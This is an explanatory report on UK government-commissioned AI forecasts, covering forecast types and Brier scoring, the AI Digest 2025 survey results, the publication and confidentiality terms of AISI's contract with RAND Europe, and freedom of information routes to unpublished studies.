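# Government-Commissioned AI Forecasts and the Limits on Publishing Them

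## What governments buy, and what makes a forecast checkable

Governments have to plan for artificial intelligence without knowing what it will be able to do in five years. Some public bodies therefore pay outside groups to estimate future AI developments, and these estimates are called commissioned forecasts. A ministry might want to know when AI systems will be able to carry out a cyberattack unaided, or how fast spending on AI chips will grow. The suppliers include universities, consultancies, think tanks and a few specialist forecasting groups. The contract requires the group to hand over a deliverable, which is usually a report but sometimes a dataset, a briefing or a software tool.

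The public can't check such a forecast if the client never publishes it, or if its wording is too loose for anyone to say, years later, whether it was right.

### The products

People use the word "forecast" for several different things. The simplest is a trend analysis, in which someone measures how a quantity has changed and, if the client wants a look ahead, extends the trend. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, gives an example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The hard part is deciding whether doubling is the right rate, and people disagree about that. The median expert who answered the same question expected 7.3% in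 2027.

A scenario describes a possible future, usually without giving a probability. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, a story from the AI Futures Project, a small research group, in which AI systems take over AI research and AI capabilities then increase rapidly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US policy research organisation, argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that governments should treat most AI forecasts roughly as scenarios. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. A government can therefore have good reasons to buy scenarios even though their accuracy can't be scored.

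An expert survey collects the opinions of people in the field. Katja Grace and colleagues ran a large one among AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the 2023 median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that changing only the framing of a question, and not the definition, can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. These are large differences for a number that officials may present to ministers as "what experts expect".

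Finally, probability forecasts put a number on how likely a specified event is. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of more than 330 experts, along with 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely it was that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median answer in both groups was about 20%.

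### How governments pay

A public body that gives a grant funds work the recipient has usually proposed, and the recipient can normally publish the results. Under a procurement contract, officials specify what they want and choose a supplier, either through a competition or by direct award, which means without a competition. Larger purchases generally leave a contract notice, the official public record of the buyer, supplier, value and dates, with a short description. The client may also keep publication control, which is a contractual right to decide whether, when and how the deliverable is published.

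Retainers and consultations are harder to trace because neither has to produce a document. Under a retainer, the government pays a regular fee to get advice when it needs it. In a consultation, officials ask an outside group for its view, sometimes for a fee.

Governments can also do the work themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. It also publishes its own Frontier AI Trends Report. Because civil servants write that report, no outside group is paid for it, so it is not a commissioned forecast and there is no contract to look up.

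The place to check who commissioned a forecast is its funding statement, not the supplier's name. RAND does a great deal of work for governments, but Sarma and colleagues started their study on their own initiative and paid for it from RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts.

### Scoring a forecast

A scorable forecast has a date, a probability or range, and a clear test of whether it came true. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, the median expert gives a 50% chance that, by 2030, an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures this, so readers can look up the answer. A statement such as "AI agents are likely to transform software work in the coming years" can't be scored because it has no specific date,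 probability or test.

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for uninformative forecasts.

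Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose the true chance is 80%. A forecaster who gives 80% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.20, and so does hedging down to 60%. The benefit of honesty only becomes visible over many questions. A single outcome isn't enough to distinguish a good 80% forecast from a bad one, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen a fifth of the time.

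Somebody also has to decide whether the event happened once the date has passed. Forecasters call this decision the resolution, and it can matter more than the forecast. In the panel's question about Millennium Prize Problems, a problem counted as solved only if the Clay Mathematics Institute recognized it as solved, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Mayland noticed this and put the chance for 2027 at only 2%. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomes the proof as a moment of enormous historic significance, but adds that the prize rules also concern broad acceptance, and defends an unhurried evaluation. Although AI has solved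 a Millennium Prize Problem, on Mayland's reading the question for 2027 will still resolve as "no" unless the institute changes its rules.

The writer Benjamin Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he calls that estimate "woefully off". In the ordinary sense it was, and its Brier score would be 0.86. If Clay's two-year rule applies, the same estimate will score 0.005, close to the perfect score of 0.

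### Four tests for a commission

Anyone trying to judge a government's commissioned forecast can ask four things about it:

1. Is the commission visible? A contract notice, a grant list or a supplier's disclosure page will do.
2. Is the deliverable known to exist? A contract may call for a report that the supplier never finished, or that turned into a phone call.
3. Is the deliverable published?
4. Can it be scored?

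If a search for a published report turns up nothing, the finding is only that no published output was found. Claiming that a government suppressed a report requires evidence that the report existed and that someone decided to withhold it. A freedom of information request, a legal request for documents that a public body holds, can sometimes settle the matter, although exemptions apply. A "no" on the scoring question does not make a piece of work bad, for the reasons the RAND researchers give, but it does mean that the client cannot learn from the result whether to hire the same people again.

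### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The AI Digest survey is a useful comparison because no government paid for it and everything about it is public. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the full wording of each question. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 respondents forecast what the answers would be on 31 December 2025. They could also give a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with the organisers. The first five rows are benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do.

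| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
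| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The crowd forecast benchmarks well, except for a clear miss on Cybench, but did worse on effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of that gap. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' true revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from that corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

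The ranges tell a similar story. A well-calibrated group's 80% ranges should contain the answer about 80% of the time, and across the seven questions the average was 77%. On revenue it was 58%, so people were too sure of themselves exactly where they were most wrong. (The OSWorld share may be slightly out, since Epoch AI corrected the outcome from 66.3% after publishing.)

Respondents also answered yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% that the model autonomy rating would rise, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise to "high". All three questions resolved as "yes". The Brier scores for those medians are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

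That average depends heavily on whether one question is counted. OpenAI rewrote its risk framework in April 2025, dropping a fourth category, persuasion, and changing how it tracked biological and chemical risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the question on those risks would therefore resolve as ambiguous, but in the final results it counts as a "yes". Without it, the average falls from 0.26 to 0.14. Either choice is defensible, and three questions are too few to prove much about anyone's skill. But an outsider can find the change in how the question was resolved, recalculate the average and argue about it, because the wording, the forecasts and the reasons are public.

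The organisers also disclosed their own part in the survey. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland explains that he stayed anonymous on the public leaderboard because he was in charge of the resolutions and chose the scoring method. Colleagues appeared under their own names, and one of them, Jonas Vollmer, came 10th of 413. The respondents were not a representative sample, as half of them expected AI to beat humans at every task by 2030. Those with short timelines scored about the same as those with longer ones, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between them, which matters to an official choosing between advisers from the two camps.

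### Reasons for secrecy

A government may have decent reasons not to publish a forecast. An estimate of when AI models will be able to help a novice make a pathogen is useful to defenders, but it could also show an attacker where defences are weak. Publication could also discourage companies from sharing information. The AI Security Institute tests models before their release and has what it calls privileged access to how companies develop them, and companies might share less if they expected the details to be published. Officials also want candid advice, and a contractor who expects newspaper coverage may shift their estimates towards more conventional ones.

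These reasons apply much more strongly to some parts of a deliverable than to others. A forecast of benchmark scores or company revenue built from public data reveals very little. But a client that chooses which parts to release can release only the forecasts that came true.

Secrecy also has a drawback for the client. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and a secret forecast does nothing to fix that. Publishing forecasts is useful because readers can see when they are wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. Anyone relying on that panel's coding forecasts could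 quickly see that they underestimated the pace of progress.

Outside readers also catch plain mistakes. The institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the best match for events. Its report then presented those shares as the probability of each scenario. The two can differ widely, since a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think victory almost certain. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that launched the panel, pointed out the problem, and the institute changed the report's wording.

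## A UK contract that leaves publication to the client: RAND Europe on AI in infrastructure

A contract can determine, before the research starts, whether outside readers ever get the chance to catch mistakes. AISI's contract with RAND Europe is a good one to study because so many of its terms are public. RAND Europe was hired to study AI in critical national infrastructure, meaning the energy, water and other systems that a country can't easily do without. The contract ran from 5 January to 5 July 2026, with a maximum budget of £350,000 before VAT. The terms are in DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), the contract's order form, which includes the full specification. (DPS stands for dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that public bodies can buy from.) DSIT is formally the buyer because AISI is part of it.

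AISI asked for a map of the AI tools that infrastructure operators use, an analysis of how those tools could lead to harm, and practical methods that departments and regulators could use to monitor the risks. The specification does not require any probabilities. A hypothetical indicator would be the share of water companies that let AI software control their pumps, while a forecast might give a 30% chance that this share passes half by the end of 2028. Nobody can resolve that forecast without measuring the share, and an indicator kept inside government can't be used to resolve a public forecast. The publication terms would work the same way if RAND were delivering probabilities.

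RAND had to produce five deliverables:

| Due in 2026 | Deliverable | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Project schedule | Final timetable and a first risk register, for AISI's approval |
| 9 February | Landscape map | AI adoption and risks across infrastructure, with a ranked list of risk themes |
| 30 March | Draft frameworks for energy and water | "Fragility profiles" of both sectors and draft indicators |
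| 25 May | Draft cross-sector framework | Indicators and ways of collecting the data |
| 29 June | Final framework and toolkit | Tested framework, pilot protocol, guidance and briefing documents |

The order form, dated 5 December 2025, already names energy and water as the two sectors for closer study. The landscape map, which was meant to provide the first findings and a list of risk themes to guide those studies, wasn't due for another two months. RAND may well have chosen the sectors in its bid, but DSIT redacted the bid, so outsiders can't tell.

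### Ownership and the two versions

DSIT owns the intellectual property in every deliverable, so RAND's researchers could not post the original report on RAND's website if DSIT decided not to publish it. Copyright protects a report's text but not its facts, so ownership alone would not stop them from writing a new article about AI in water companies. Researchers who expect no outside readers may document their methods less carefully, but they may also write more frankly.

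The specification also asks RAND for two versions of its outputs, a redacted one for publication and an unredacted one that stays private. RAND must agree the approach to redactions with officials when they review the near-final drafts. Having two versions lets RAND give regulators the details of a sector's weak points without revealing them to attackers. It also makes it harder for DSIT to argue later that the whole report is too sensitive to release, since a publishable version should already exist.

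The specification sets no test for what RAND should redact. Suppose RAND found that a regulator did not know which AI tools the companies it oversees were using. That finding would be useful to an attacker and embarrassing for the regulator. If it were redacted, someone who read only the public version couldn't tell which reason led to the cut, and might not know that anything had been cut.

DSIT keeps "the final decision about whether and how to publish the outputs", including the redacted version. Officials are to follow internal protocols on approvals, branding, where to publish and advice from communications staff. The specification sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't require DSIT to give reasons. It also has no clause letting RAND publish if DSIT stays silent for, say, six months.

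DSIT may also reproduce material from the deliverables in its internal and external documents, crediting RAND as the source. A strategy paper could therefore cite a single figure from an unpublished RAND report, and readers would see RAND's name without the method or caveats. The terms allow this, but there is no evidence that DSIT has done it.

### Sign-off, comments and payment

Three people on the client's side sign off the final outputs: the project manager, the research lead and the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project. Any client checks the work it pays for, and AISI's researchers know a lot about advanced AI, so their comments may well improve the work. But the sign-off covers everything in the document, and the specification does not distinguish between correcting factual errors and objecting to how something is worded.

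AISI would also hear about an awkward finding long before it reached a draft. RAND has to send DSIT a written update every week and describe its emerging findings at project meetings, which are weekly at first and at least fortnightly after that. It also has to revise its outputs in response to detailed feedback from AISI researchers. A client in such close contact can steer a report by showing more interest in some findings than in others, without striking out a sentence.

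DSIT pays a separate price for each of the five deliverables, but redacted the prices on commercial grounds. If a document needs "significant rounds of comment" before officials accept it, DSIT pays nothing extra for the additional drafting. The specification also states that engagement "to ensure that the final documents will be acceptable is essential".

This is sensible for the taxpayer, because otherwise a supplier could hand in a sloppy first draft and charge for fixing it. But it makes disagreement more expensive for RAND than for AISI. If an extra round takes two researchers a week, at an assumed £1,000 a day each, it costs RAND £10,000, or about 3% of the maximum budget. RAND could absorb that once or twice to defend a conclusion it cared about. It would be less likely to do so over the wording of a single paragraph, such as a change from a "serious" risk to a "potential" one. AISI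 would lose time rather than money, but it had little time to spare, because the last deliverable was due six days before the contract expired.

The one real safeguard is that RAND must arrange independent quality assurance for all its deliverables. DSIT suggests an external academic as one option. A reviewer who had seen an early draft might notice if a conclusion later became milder. But RAND chooses the reviewer, and neither side has to publish the review.

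Showing that the client had changed a finding would require successive drafts, the officials' comments or a participant's account, none of which is public for this contract. The terms gave AISI several ways to influence what RAND wrote, but it is unknown whether AISI used them improperly, or at all.

### The standard confidentiality terms

The order form also brings in standard terms from the Crown Commercial Service (CCS), the central purchasing agency that became the Government Commercial Agency (GCA) on 1 April 2026. DSIT placed the RAND order through the agency's purchasing system for AI. According to GCA's web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, public bodies can also use the system to buy chatbots and medical imaging software. The standard terms therefore have to suit software vendors as well as research institutes, which may be why some look odd when applied to research.

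RAND's order uses version 1.0.1 of the core terms. The clauses described here come from two similar sets of terms. GCA's *Core Terms* (2020) belong to another of the agency's purchasing systems, and CCS's *Core Terms* (2021) are version 1.0.3. RAND's wording may differ in detail.

Under the 2020 terms, each side must keep the other's confidential information secret and use it only for the contract. There are exceptions for information that was already public, that the recipient already had or worked out independently, or that the law requires it to disclose. The buyer may also disclose confidential information when Parliament asks for it, or when it reasonably considers disclosure necessary or appropriate for its public functions. The supplier has no matching right to disclose information in the public interest.

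This duty applies to what one side receives from the other, for instance if AISI gave RAND details about a particular power company. Whether it covers RAND's own findings is less clear. The uncertainty may not matter much in practice, because DSIT owns the deliverables and the CCS terms let a supplier use newly created intellectual property only to carry out the contract, and only while it lasts.

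The GCA terms also forbid a supplier from publicising the contract "in any way" without the buyer's written consent. A contract may be missing from a supplier's disclosure page because the buyer never agreed to its being listed, so its absence is not evidence of how the work went. The buyer's own notices are a better source than suppliers' websites for tracing commissioned forecasts.

If somebody asks a supplier for information about the contract, the supplier has 48 hours to tell the buyer. The buyer may discuss the matter with the supplier, but the extent, content and format of any disclosure are for the buyer to decide, and the decision "does not need to be reasonable". (That settles things only between the two parties. Freedom of information law still binds the department.)

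Under the CCS terms, a buyer can end the contract immediately if the supplier breaches confidentiality, and can charge it the reasonable cost of finding a replacement. The duty of confidentiality continues after the contract ends. The buyer can also terminate immediately if the supplier or its affiliates "embarrass" it or diminish public trust in it. A researcher about to write that a department had ignored a risk for years might wonder whether that clause applies. The drafters probably had scandals in mind, and the clause is a standard one that applies to chatbot vendors as much as to research institutes. Its presence in the terms is not evidence that anyone has ever used it against a research finding.

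### AISI's grants

AISI's Systemic Safety grants cover some of the same ground as the RAND contract, but their publication rule is close to the opposite. The call for proposals listed critical national infrastructure among its subjects and invited research on how vulnerable society would be to advanced AI over the next two to five years. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, recipients own the intellectual property they create, must make "every reasonable effort" to get what they learn to the public, and must release any software under an open-source licence. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder that helped run the scheme, can agree exceptions in writing.

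These grants went up to £200,000, so the sums are not very different from RAND's. The subject can't fully explain the secrecy either, as AISI was willing to let academics publish on the vulnerability of infrastructure. The intended use is a more likely explanation. RAND was building a tool for regulators and had to involve them in designing and testing it, and they may hold information about companies that they can't release. A university team with a grant would usually depend less on that kind of access.

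Grants still give the funder influence, mostly at the start. AISI made the final choice of projects, selecting 20 according to its *Grants* page. Recipients send quarterly progress updates, and the funders can suspend payment if they judge performance unacceptable. AISI also planned a second phase with larger grants, which gave recipients a reason to stay on good terms with it. None of these conditions lets AISI veto publication.

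It is harder to tell who controls publication under the Challenge Fund, another AISI scheme, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. On its grants page, the AI Security Institute describes how one of its "research sponsors" works with shortlisted applicants to revise their proposals, so AISI staff can help shape the research question before any funding is paid. The page gives no publication terms. In the fund's notice, DSIT (2025) refers applicants to a separate grant agreement, which would normally contain such terms. In an example agreement, AISI describes a grant as a contribution to the recipient's eligible costs, which doesn't establish who may publish.

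### Other DSIT and AISI contracts

In December 2024 AISI hired Faculty Science, a British AI company, for an initial three months. DSIT redacted even the subject of the work from its order form, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), but left one special term visible. Under that term, AISI owns the intellectual property and Faculty gets a perpetual licence to use it, provided that it tells AISI beforehand. AISI can then refuse only with "reasonable justification". RAND's order form has no special terms. The Faculty clause covers reuse and does not directly address publication, but it shows that AISI will sometimes accept less control than the standard terms would give it.

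DSIT hired the consultancy Perspective Economics for its AI Sector Study 2024, using another form with the same title, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025). The form lists no special terms. The published file omits the specification, the part of RAND's contract that contains the publication clause, so it is unclear whether Perspective Economics accepted a similar clause. "Forecasting" and "horizon scanning" appear on the form only in a long list of filter categories for the purchasing system, so they are not evidence that DSIT asked for a forecast.

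Much less is public about the work done under AISI's largest research contracts. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, has one worth £3 million that runs from January 2025 to January 2027. In the award notice, DSIT (2025) describes it as a way for AISI to commission work "at pace", with a separate statement of work for each project as the need arises. A reader therefore can't tell how many projects the contract covers or whether any of them dealt with the future of AI.

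Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won a £5 million contract in July 2025 to support AISI's research and testing on the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models. DSIT received 18 bids, although its notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025), classes the contract as an award without a prior call for competition. DSIT placed the order through the AI purchasing system it later used for RAND, in which buyers invite approved suppliers to compete. Ownership and confidentiality terms like RAND's probably apply, unless the two sides changed them.

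In October 2025 DSIT directly awarded SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management, a £63,542.92 contract to review AISI's risk assessment methods, citing "absence of competition for technical reasons". Control over publication would matter a good deal here, because the client would be deciding whether to publish criticism of itself. The notice is easy to miss because its title is just *Justification* (DSIT, 2025).

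The Frontier Economics, Rethink Priorities and SaferAI notices contain no publication terms, though the contracts themselves may well have some.

### No published output found by December 2026

Web searches found no published map, framework or toolkit from the RAND infrastructure contract by December 2026. The searches were not exhaustive, and RAND or DSIT could have released something under an unexpected title.

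*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) is easy to mistake for a report from the infrastructure contract, but it belongs to a different project. It describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers facing a simulated AI crisis. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and published the report on 1 July 2026, four days before the infrastructure contract expired. Its publication shows that work involving both RAND and AISI can become public, so a general rule against publishing can't explain the lack of an infrastructure report.

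There are several ordinary reasons why the toolkit might not have been published. The work may have run late. The order form shows when RAND's work was due, but no public record confirms that RAND delivered the final toolkit or that officials signed it off. AISI may also have passed the toolkit straight to regulators and departments, its intended users from the start, which would count as success under the contract. And five months is not very long for a document that needs redaction, sign-off and communications advice, particularly when DSIT has no deadline for deciding whether to publish.

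## Three small UK studies of AI's future, traced from contract to result

RAND Europe's infrastructure contract has a public specification. DSIT has also paid a total of £165,179 for three smaller studies that appear to concern the future of AI itself, but the public record for each is little more than a contract notice with a one-line description. Web searches up to December 2026 found no published report that can be firmly tied to any of them.

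| Description in the notice | Supplier | Contract dates | Value | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks | Rethink Priorities | 8 January to 28 March 2024 | £66,201, raised from £44,134 | Direct award |
| AGI/ASI Assessment Study for AI | RAND Europe | 10 March to 30 April 2025 | £49,800 | Order from a list of approved suppliers |
| Horizon Scanning Function SOH Study For AI | Cranfield University | 10 March to 30 April 2025 | £49,178 | Order from a list of approved suppliers |

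### The 2024 forecasting contract

Of the three contracts, only the one with Rethink Priorities mentions forecasting in its description. In the notice, DSIT (2024) does not state which AI developments it wanted forecast, how far ahead, or whether it asked for probabilities. It also names no deliverable and gives no publication terms.

On 19 March 2024, nine days before the contract ended, DSIT edited the notice to record a longer contract and a price increase of exactly 50%. Adding a third month to a two-month contract at the same rate would produce that increase, though the notice doesn't show the original end date. An increase of 50% was also the most that the procurement regulations then allowed for some kinds of contract change.

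DSIT may have increased the forecasting contract because it liked the early forecasts, but it is at least as likely that it made a single administrative decision to extend everything. It had a second contract with Rethink Priorities at the same time, for sets of tasks used to test AI systems, and raised that one by exactly half as well, from £155,011.76 to £232,517.64 (DSIT, 2024). Both contracts started on 8 January, and DSIT edited both notices on the same day.

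DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')* (2024) states that the department held no competition for the testing contract because only Rethink Priorities could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons". The forecasting notice gives no reason, and the testing contract's reason doesn't apply to forecasting, since a shortage of groups able to build AI tests would not imply a shortage of forecasters. The forecasting contract was also worth far less than the roughly £140,000 at which the regulations normally required an advertised competition.

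DSIT's two notices for the testing contract also give different award dates, 1 January and 15 February 2024, so dates used to match a report to a contract may be wrong by several weeks.

### Who did the forecasting

Rethink Priorities does its own research and hosts other groups through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity lends a newer project its legal and tax status and handles its payroll and contracts, while the project's founders keep control of the work. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* lists the groups the charity supported during 2024, including Epoch (now Epoch AI); Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds forecasting tools. DSIT could have signed a contract with Rethink Priorities for work that one of these groups carried out.

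Epoch AI is the most likely of them. An earlier version of its funding page, *Our Funding*, listed a "consultation" for DSIT dated April 2024, just after the Rethink Priorities contract ended on 28 March. April might be when Epoch finished or was paid, or the consultation might have been a separate job. Epoch's *2024 Impact Report* also mentions consultations for DSIT but names no output. The current funding page gives the date only as "2024/25", which is too broad to show how closely the two dates match.

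An order form might answer the question. DSIT published one for a later Rethink Priorities contract, on tests of AI hacking skills, and it names a key subcontractor, Crystal Peak. The forecasting contract may have had a similar form. But Rethink Priorities can hire a sponsored project's team as its own employees, and might then not list the project as a subcontractor. The form's list of key staff might still identify the team, but DSIT redacted that list from the later form as personal information.

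### A possible result of the 2024 contract

In August 2024, Epoch published a report that may have come out of the contract, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers which parts of their own work AI would take over in the next five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. All eight thought automation would come first in engineering tasks such as coding and debugging.

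These predictions have a rough date, 2029, but no probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score. The participants' answers about two sample tasks are easier to check. Owen showed them two tasks for testing AI systems: changing how a model processes text and measuring the effect, and fixing a difficult programming error. Six of the eight said that AI able to do such tasks unaided would automate a substantial share of researchers' hours. Once AI systems pass the tests, someone can measure whether those hours fall. The full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), suggests recording researchers' screens to measure how they use their time, because the participants' own estimates were approximate and speculative.

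The AI Security Institute (AISI) paid for the interviews. Owen acknowledges the funding, and so does AISI in a short post on its site. The report therefore matches the contract's department, comes from a group that Rethink Priorities hosted, and was published five months after the contract ended.

These three facts don't prove that the report was the deliverable, because they would also hold if AISI had funded the interviews under a separate agreement. The report's subject is also much narrower than "AI developments, outcomes and risks", and Owen describes the funding as meant to build evidence on AI's contribution to AI research. The report may be one of several products of the contract, with the others unpublished, or it may be unrelated to the contract. A payment record or a specification naming the interviews would show which is true.

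### The two 2025 studies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would do it much better. DSIT (2025) describes the RAND Europe study only by its title. The "assessment" would be a commissioned forecast if it estimated when AGI will arrive, but not if it only compared definitions or judged whether the department should take other people's estimates seriously.

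Cranfield's title is even harder to interpret. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change, and it normally produces a list of things to watch, without probabilities. DSIT (2025) does not explain "SOH" in the Cranfield notice. The word "function" is also ambiguous, because a horizon-scanning team may have ordered a study of AI, or the department may have wanted advice on how such a team should follow AI. The second kind of study need not contain any claim about the future.

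DSIT awarded both contracts on 6 March 2025, gave each supplier just over seven weeks, and paid each slightly less than £50,000. These similarities suggest a single purchasing plan, perhaps with a spending cap, and officials may have meant to read the two reports together. The notices don't show whether other suppliers could bid, because the procedure they name covers both small competitions and direct purchases from the approved list.

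RAND has since published two AGI studies that are easy to mistake for the missing one, but neither appears to be it. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) recommends presenting a report to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government, which would be odd in a study for a British ministry. Nothing connects the 102-page document to the DSIT contract. The AGI forecasting study by Sarma and colleagues is closer in subject, but RAND funded it itself, so it can't be the deliverable.

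### What the searches covered

General web searches for the Rethink Priorities contract turned up the Epoch report, but nothing proven to be the contract's result. One general search for the RAND study and two for the Cranfield study found no deliverable. None of these searches separately covered GOV.UK, parliamentary papers, released freedom of information responses, or RAND's and Cranfield's own websites.

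The finding is therefore weak. A report could be on GOV.UK under a new title, or a minister could have described one in a written answer to an MP. Someone continuing the search could also try the papers that ministers deposit in the parliamentary libraries, and WhatDoTheyKnow, a website for making public freedom of information requests. All three commissions are visible, but it isn't established that any supplier delivered a final report, and there is no evidence that anyone suppressed one.

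### The 12-week rule

Government Social Research, the civil service profession for departments' social researchers, has a publication protocol that covers work by contractors as well as officials. Under the 2015 version, departments should publish research within 12 weeks of agreeing the final output.

Suppose DSIT agreed each final report on the last day of its contract. The deadline for the Rethink Priorities work would have been 20 June 2024, and for the other two 23 July 2025. The first date fell two weeks before a general election, when departments hold back most publications, and the election brought in a new government. A report due that summer could easily have slipped for months without anyone objecting to its contents. (The delay would also fit the August date of Epoch's report, though it would fit a great many other things.)

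The protocol has gaps. The 12 weeks start when the department agrees that the output is final, so a report that stays in draft is never late. The protocol isn't law, and outsiders can't enforce it at a tribunal. It also covers only social research. A study of how AI will affect jobs would presumably count, but officials could reasonably classify an estimate of when AI will reach human-level performance as technical analysis. The Government Office for Science's 2010 guidelines on scientific advice also favour openness, but they set no comparable deadline.

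### Asking for the reports

Anyone can request information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. A department normally has 20 working days to reply. It must usually say whether it holds the information, and then release it unless an exemption applies. The first duty may be more useful here. If DSIT replied that it held no final report from Cranfield, that would suggest that the study was unfinished or that the department had failed to keep the report. If DSIT said it held a report but refused to release it, that would be the first evidence of a decision to withhold it.

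Several exemptions could apply:

| Exemption | What it protects | How it might apply to the three studies |
|---|---|---|
| Future publication (section 22) | Information that the department already intended to publish when the request arrived | DSIT would need a genuine plan to publish, but not a date |
| Research in progress (section 22A) | A continuing research programme with a report to come, where early release would do harm | Hard to use now that the contracts have ended, unless they fed into a longer programme |
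| Policy formulation (section 35) | Information about policy that the government is still developing | Probably the strongest, because AI policy is always under development |
| Commercial interests (section 43) | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm someone's business | Fits prices and a supplier's methods better than findings |
| National security (section 24) | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Could cover passages on weapons or cyberattacks |
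| Security bodies (section 23) | Information from or about bodies such as GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Could cover anything that GCHQ contributed |

For every exemption in the table except section 23, the department must also weigh the public interest in release against the public interest in secrecy. The exemptions protect information rather than documents, so the department can't withhold a whole report just because one chapter is sensitive. A requester who disagrees can ask for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner, and then appeal to a tribunal.

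Section 35 would probably cause the longest argument. DSIT would only have to show that the information relates to making policy, not that releasing it would do damage. But the Act requires departments to have particular regard to the public interest in releasing facts that inform a decision, and once the government has taken the decision, the exemption no longer covers statistical information used as background. It is unclear whether a forecast counts as statistical information. A chart of past spending on AI chips surely does, but a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 is a judgement expressed as a number. DSIT might therefore have to release the chart but could still contest releasing the probability.

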